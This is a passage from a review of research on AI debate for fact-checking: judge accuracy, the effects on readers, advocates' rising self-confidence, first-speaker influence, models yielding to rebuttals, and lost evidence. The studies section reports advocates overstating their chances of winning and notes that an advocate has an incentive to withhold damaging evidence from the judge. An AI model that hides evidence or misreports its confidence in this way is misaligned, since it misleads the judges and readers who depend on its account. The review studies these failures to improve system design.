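Rahman and colleagues repeated the sessions with models as judges. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B after 70.7%, about the same as people. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3% when it received a persona, a description of one participant's background and beliefs about COVID-19, and to 78.5% when the debaters could read the persona too.

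GPT-4o judged more accurately after debates when it was given personas, which is odd because the personas had it imitate people who are often wrong. After consultancies, personas raised its agreement with the human judges from 52.2% to 64.7%, but after debates it agreed with them 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without. Its higher accuracy after debates may therefore have come from something else in the longer prompt, so it is weak support for using personas in a fact-checking system.

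### People and models in the same experiment

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of practised judges by giving each person only one session. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government funded exploratory research into such flights and gave up when they proved unworkable.

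Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. They had no documents and relied on the model's own knowledge. The judges chose a statement, read the finished debate and chose again. Unlike judges in the consultancies, they couldn't ask questions.

Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who began with the wrong statement switched more often (35%) than people who began with the right one (11%), so the low starting point doesn't explain the rise. In the consultancies, about four in ten people switched, whether they had started with the right statement or the wrong one. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did after debates.

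The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Two other groups read debates in the same way before a group discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. That is still a useful improvement, but the judges remained wrong about four times in ten.

The gain in the study by Carro and colleagues was at least as large as in the study by Rahman and colleagues, although Carro's judges couldn't ask questions. The comparison is loose because the claims, debaters and participants all differed, but it suggests that people can benefit from a debate without asking questions. Both studies used three rounds in every debate and recorded no verdicts between rounds.

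The same debates improved the accuracy of model judges much less than that of human judges. The table shows how often each judge was right before and after reading a debate. The models in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People (basic debate condition) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
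| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were larger than chance would easily explain. The title is therefore slightly too negative about models, although most of them didn't benefit. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge in the table, did no better than chance after reading arguments from a much stronger model.

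Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, so that about half started with the wrong belief, as the people did. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, while the other large models hardly changed. Each model was instructed to answer from its assigned viewpoint but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons, so the results may depend partly on which instruction each model followed more closely.

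When a fact-checking system uses a model as judge, evidence from people therefore can't replace a test of that model. The test should include the judge's verdict before any debate. Without that baseline, 90.4% after three rounds would look like a success for debate, although GPT-5.2 achieved most of that without debate. Debate may help more with fact-checks of recent events, because the judge can't know the answer from its training. But if the system gives the judge the documents, as DebateCV does, the judge may again have little to learn from the advocates.

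### Discussion and voting after the debate

A newsroom could also have several people read the debate. Carro and colleagues had judges give individual verdicts and then discuss the claim in small groups in a chat room for three to ten minutes. The debate had raised these judges' accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and it was 62.2% after the discussion. A few judges changed their verdicts, about equally often in each direction.

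Voting seemed to improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by the judges' confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Neither result is surprising, since a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time should be right about 65% of the time.

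Discussion could do more harm when the judges were copies of one model. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their score fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. When they didn't have to agree, copies in the minority switched sides about three times as often as copies in the majority, and those with the right answer switched somewhat more often than those with the wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but they also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement.

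### Readers who see a finished debate

Most people who encounter a fact-check see a verdict that someone else has reached, rather than judging a debate themselves. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how such readers are affected by ED2D, a version of Debate-to-Detect that looks up evidence on Wikipedia. ED2D keeps the stages of Debate-to-Detect and uses GPT-4o in every role, and its free exchange normally lasts one round.

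ED2D was right on 77.9% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed in the first half of 2025. A plain debate with evidence scored 70.7% and a single call with evidence scored 69.4%, so most of ED2D's lead over the single call came from its more elaborate design.

For the reader study, Han and colleagues recruited 200 people and showed each ten true and ten false claims. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw the Snopes article, ED2D's verdict with the full debate and its evidence, or both. Half of the participants saw claims that ED2D had labelled correctly, and the other half saw claims that it had labelled incorrectly. Han and colleagues warned everyone that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and offered a bonus for correct answers. The table shows how often readers were right.

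| Readers saw | False claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.6% | 59.6% | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 52.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 68.0% | 92.4% | 75.6% |

When ED2D was right, it helped readers nearly as much as the professional Snopes article did. Han and colleagues call the two comparable, although Snopes was ahead by five points on false claims and almost eight on true ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in the false claims fell from 3.46 to 2.85 with ED2D and to 2.77 with Snopes.

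When ED2D was wrong, its readers judged claims about 17 points less accurately than people who had seen no explanation. They also became more willing to share the false claims. Readers who also saw the Snopes article did better than people with no explanation, but ED2D's wrong verdict reduced the article's benefit. They judged 68% of the false claims correctly, compared with 81% for those who saw only the Snopes article.

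ED2D mislabelled 49 of the 252 false claims and 50 of the 196 true ones. If the claims in the reader study were typical, people who used ED2D for the whole collection would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 65% for people with no help and 86% for readers of Snopes. ED2D would therefore do more good than harm on average, but its users would still be right less often than the system itself, because readers in the study sometimes rejected its correct verdicts and often accepted its wrong ones.

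Readers who had seen ED2D's correct debates also did better on ten new claims shown without explanations. They were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for readers who had seen only claims. Han and colleagues did not give this test to readers who had seen incorrect debates, so it is unclear how a mix of correct and incorrect debates would affect accuracy on new claims.

The transcripts of ED2D's wrong verdicts also contained arguments for the right answer, made by the side that lost. Seeing both sides evidently wasn't enough to protect readers once the system had declared a winner. But in the study by Rahman and colleagues, people heard both sides and reached their own verdicts, and they changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. An editor might therefore do better to read the arguments before seeing the model's verdict. Han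 and colleagues didn't test that order, a verdict without a transcript, or a shorter debate, so the verdict alone could account for much of the effect on readers, good and bad.

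## What transcripts show about how longer debates go wrong

The verdict alone doesn't show where a debate went wrong, so researchers record each agent's answer and confidence after every round, or read the exchange itself. Most of the studies below used consensus debates or ordinary conversations, and none used fact-checks argued by advocates, so their results apply better to some parts of a fact-checking system than to others.

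### Both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured advocates' confidence in 60 debates on six policy motions. The advocates came from a pool of ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The two sides wrote their opening, rebuttal and closing speeches simultaneously. After each speech, each advocate privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory.

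Only one side can win, so the two bets should average 50. They averaged 72.9 after the openings, before either side had read anything from the other, then 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches. One advocate may have good reason to become more confident if its opponent argues badly, but they can't both be right to. In 61.7% of the debates, both final bets were above 75.

Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

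Prasad and Nguyen tried to reduce overconfidence by asking each advocate to consider why its opponent might win. In debates between copies of the same model, confidence then rose by only three points, from 67.0 to 70.1, instead of eleven. The advocates were still far too confident, and telling them the true odds kept their confidence much closer to 50.

A four-round version added a second rebuttal and used five of the ten models in 28 debates. Average confidence rose from 49.7 to 58.6, about the same increase as in the three-round debates, so the extra round did not clearly make the problem worse. Among individual models, o3-mini's confidence rose from 53.8 to 72.9, while that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed roughly level.

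Prasad and Nguyen attribute the low starting point to the choice of models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same five models averaged about 73 at the start of the main debates. They averaged 47 when told in the prompt that their odds were even, so the four-round prompt may have been similar. Prasad and Nguyen treat the four-round experiment as supplementary.

The bets are an imperfect measure because the betting rules did not reward honest estimates. One advocate decided to bet the maximum because it expected its copy to do the same. But another model compared the bets in the main debates with the advocates' private reasoning and judged that they matched in 94% of cases.

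An advocate's confidence in winning is different from the judge's confidence in the verdict, and the difference matters when a system relies on the advocate's confidence. PROClaim, for example, can end a debate because the advocates' scores for themselves have levelled off, but both sides' scores can level off at a high value while the claim is still unresolved.

Confidence in the answer itself can also become less informative. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran consensus debates on tasks such as medical questions, financial calculations and programming. The agents were open-weight models, from Llama-3.2-3B to gpt-oss-120B. In most tasks, three to seven agents debated for up to five rounds, and each gave an answer and a confidence score in every round.

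Average confidence rose by 5.5 points to 93.1 in debates that ended with the right answer, and by 10.5 points to 89.3 in those that ended with a wrong one. These figures imply that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank from about nine points to four, so confidence would have been a better guide after round one for an editor choosing which answers to recheck. In Ji's panel, however, confidence became slightly more informative in round two, so this loss is not inevitable.

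### The first speaker's advantage

When agents in a consensus debate speak in turn, the first influences what all the others write. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured this effect with teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, such as Gemini 3 Flash with two copies of GPT-4o mini. Ten teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions. Each agent spoke once per round for four rounds, and a majority vote decided the team's answer. The stronger model spoke either first or last in every round.

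Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the two models had given different answers on their own and the pair then chose one of those answers. The pair chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Both are higher than the 62.3% that the stronger model scored alone, although the debates used twelve turns instead of one.

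In one example, the question was how engineers choose the standard dimensions of a key, the small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. By itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that they use the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two copies of a weaker model spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted their answer without mentioning its own, and the team kept it for all four rounds. The agents could not recover the right answer in later rounds because none of them had proposed it.

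Xu and colleagues then told the stronger model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to change its answer only on strong evidence. In the example, it now defended the right answer, and the other two agents adopted it in round two. Across all questions, this instruction raised accuracy by 1.6 points, to 68.1%, when the stronger model spoke last. That was still slightly below the team's accuracy when the stronger model simply went first. The opposite instruction, to accommodate the others, lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

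Giving the stronger model more influence did not always help. When Xu and colleagues also made the weaker agents more accommodating, the agents as a group chose the stronger model's answer more often, but accuracy fell to 67.2%, evidently because the weaker agents had something useful to contribute.

An advocate with a fixed side cannot adopt its opponent's answer, so speaking order could affect a fact-check mainly by influencing the judge. The direction of that effect is hard to predict. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which independently written opinions had more influence when placed later in the prompt. DebateCV always has the supporting advocate speak first, and running some debates with the opposing advocate first would show whether the order matters.

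One side can also have an advantage even when neither goes first. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, where both sides wrote at the same time, model juries picked the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time.

### Agreement and accuracy over the rounds

Xu and colleagues chose four rounds after a pilot on 50 graduate-level science questions. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed rose sharply in the first few rounds and had mostly levelled off by round four. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, with most of the gain between rounds one and four, so by this account agreement did not rise much faster than accuracy.

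But similar curves don't mean the agents agreed because they had found the right answer. If two of three agents are wrong and the third joins them, agreement rises but the majority answer stays wrong. Accuracy changes only when the majority answer changes, so agreement can keep rising after the team has stopped correcting its mistakes.

Pitre and colleagues counted how often the majority answer changed during debate in six of their question sets. The first-round majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and about a third of these ended with the right answer. When the first-round majority was right, it became wrong about one time in ten. Debate therefore corrected more answers than it made wrong, except on ethical judgements, where it changed 12.3% of the answers from right to wrong and corrected 3.3%.

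Some of these repairs may have happened because agents answered late, not because they were persuaded. Agents in many debates gave no answer at some point, and on the medical questions the first-round majority was right only 7% of the time, which is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test.

Debates that ended in agreement after round one were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer debates. As with DebateCV, harder questions may account for much of the difference, but a system should still give late agreement less weight than immediate agreement.

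### Giving way to a rebuttal

A model may judge two arguments differently depending on whether it reads them together or receives one as a challenge to its own answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this with eight models on multiple-choice questions. When a model disagreed with another model, they either presented the other model's reasoning as a rebuttal in the next turn of the conversation or showed the model both answers in a single prompt and had it choose the more accurate one.

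The table shows how often five of the models switched to the other answer. The models started out right on about half of the questions, and the challenger was right whenever they were wrong, so the switching rates also determine how often each model ended up right.

| Model | Left a right answer: rebuttal | Left a right answer: together | Left a wrong answer: rebuttal | Left a wrong answer: together | Right at the end: rebuttal | Right at the end: together |
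|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% | 59% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% | 61% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% | 56% | 63% |

Every model except GPT-4o mini abandoned right answers more often after a rebuttal, though the difference for DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance. These models also abandoned wrong answers more often. For six of the eight, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and final accuracy with and without rebuttals differed by no more than two points. Only Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout did clearly worse with rebuttals.

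The cancellation depends on the models being right only half the time at the start. Suppose a judge is right about 80 of 100 claims before the debate and an opponent always argues for the other label. If the judge switched at the same rates as GPT-4.1, it would be right about 71 claims after a rebuttal and 77 after reading both arguments together. Switching does more harm when the judge's first verdict is usually right, and in both conditions this judge would do better to keep it.

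Kim and Khashabi recommend asking the model to evaluate the competing answers in a new session. A fact-checking system can do the same by having a fresh judge read the finished transcript. If the judge instead gives a provisional verdict after each round and then reads the next rebuttal in the same conversation, it is closer to the condition in which most models dropped their original answers. Consensus debates put every agent in that position from round two onward.

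The framing of an argument can also sway judges. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) selected debates in which framing had changed at least one model judge's verdict. In those debates, it shifted human judges' choices by 8.6 percentage points on average.

### Losing track of a long exchange

Models often do worse when they receive a task over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that average performance fell from 90% when a model received the whole task at once to 65% when the same information arrived in pieces. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations and affected every model tested, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that made an early mistake tended not to recover.

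Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scores answers to patients' real questions and follow-ups out of 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops may be partly because follow-up questions are harder to answer. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 in conversations where the user's request changed, and some models lost up to about 30% of their single-turn accuracy.

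All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did worse when the task came in pieces, and the models that scored best on complete tasks did not always have the smallest drops. But *MIRAGE* (2026), which tested how well models use evidence from earlier in a conversation, found GPT-5 almost unaffected, with a retention score of 94.0% compared with 73.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Searching for documents doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that some systems retrieved the evidence they needed but failed to use it across turns. For some search methods, combining the conversation into a single request recovered all the lost accuracy.

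In a fact-check, unlike in these tests, the claim stays the same throughout. If the evidence is fixed, the documents stay the same too, and a judge that reads the finished transcript receives everything in one prompt. The risk is greater for advocates, for judges that take part in every round, and for systems that retrieve more documents as the debate goes on.

Debates themselves show one small sign of the problem. Prasad and Nguyen used only five models in their four-round version because the other five couldn't keep to the required output format. The failure is minor, but it would stop an automated system from reading the result.

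### Evidence that never reaches the answer

A group can reach the wrong answer even when its members have all the necessary facts between them. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option. Other facts, each known to only one member, reveal the right option once the group combines them. According to *Consilience* (2026), human groups tend to repeat the facts everyone knows and mention the others less often.

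Sharing a fact doesn't guarantee that the group will use it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that groups of four models can fail at two separate points, disclosing evidence and using it. In an experiment it cites, groups of people shared more information when a model acted as facilitator, but their decisions did not improve.

Pitre and colleagues' transcripts also suggest that agents fail to use information more often than they fail to share it. A model labelled the errors in 3,211 debates that had lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. It labelled only 29 as having poor information sharing between agents. In another 300, or about 9%, an agent ignored a relevant document or tool result or didn't pass it on. In 62% of the debates, the group kept a mistaken interpretation after an agent had offered a correction or an alternative.

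The number of errors peaked in round two, when agents first saw one another's answers, partly because every debate in the sample reached round two and fewer reached later rounds. Reasoning mistakes were more common in round one, while failures to correct earlier mistakes made up a growing share of errors in later rounds.

The model also found at least one error in 91.2% of a sample of 500 successful debates. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The largest difference was in mistaken interpretations that persisted after a correction, which appeared in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. The labelling may have exaggerated this gap, because the prompt included the outcome only for failed debates.

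Adding agents made it harder for a minority to sway the group. With three agents, a correct minority answer failed to prevail in 11.4% of debates and helped the group reach the correct answer in 7.9%. With seven agents, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. Adding evidence helped much more than adding agents. Access to documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

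Advocates in a debate have a stronger incentive to withhold evidence. In the health system by Chen and colleagues, an advocate that finds a damaging passage in its own articles has no reason to mention it, and neither its opponent nor the judge can see it. Giving the judge the articles would make the passage available, but the judge would still have to notice and use it.

### Which failures depend on the number of rounds

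Overconfidence is the failure that most clearly grows with more rounds. The advocates in Prasad and Nguyen's main experiment became more confident after each speech, and a judge that counts repeated arguments as new evidence would make a similar mistake. Longer exchanges also give a model more chances to lose track, but this problem varies so much between models that a developer would have to test the one in use.

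More rounds do little to fix an error that no participant can correct. The first speaker still had an advantage after four rounds, and most majorities that started with the wrong verdict kept it. Another round also can't add evidence that an advocate withholds, or correct a mistake that every member of a panel makes when they are all the same model. Changing the documents, the models or the order of speakers is more likely to help.

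A better judge can reduce other failures without any change to the debate. A fresh judge that reads both sides together is less likely to give way to the latest rebuttal, and training greatly reduced DebateCV's unnecessary neutral verdicts. A longer debate won't fix a judge that merely summarises a critic, because that judge needs to check whether the critic's objection is right.

Stopping rules might also improve if they used changes in the agents' answers, because neither the advocates' confidence nor simple agreement is a reliable reason to end a debate. Pitre and colleagues trained a small program to predict problems one round ahead from disagreements, changed answers and stated confidence, without using the text of the arguments. In a test on 304 debates, it flagged 69% of the cases in which agents were about to agree too early, and 60% of its warnings were correct. They did not test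 whether acting on the warnings, for example by checking the evidence before the next round, would improve the answers.
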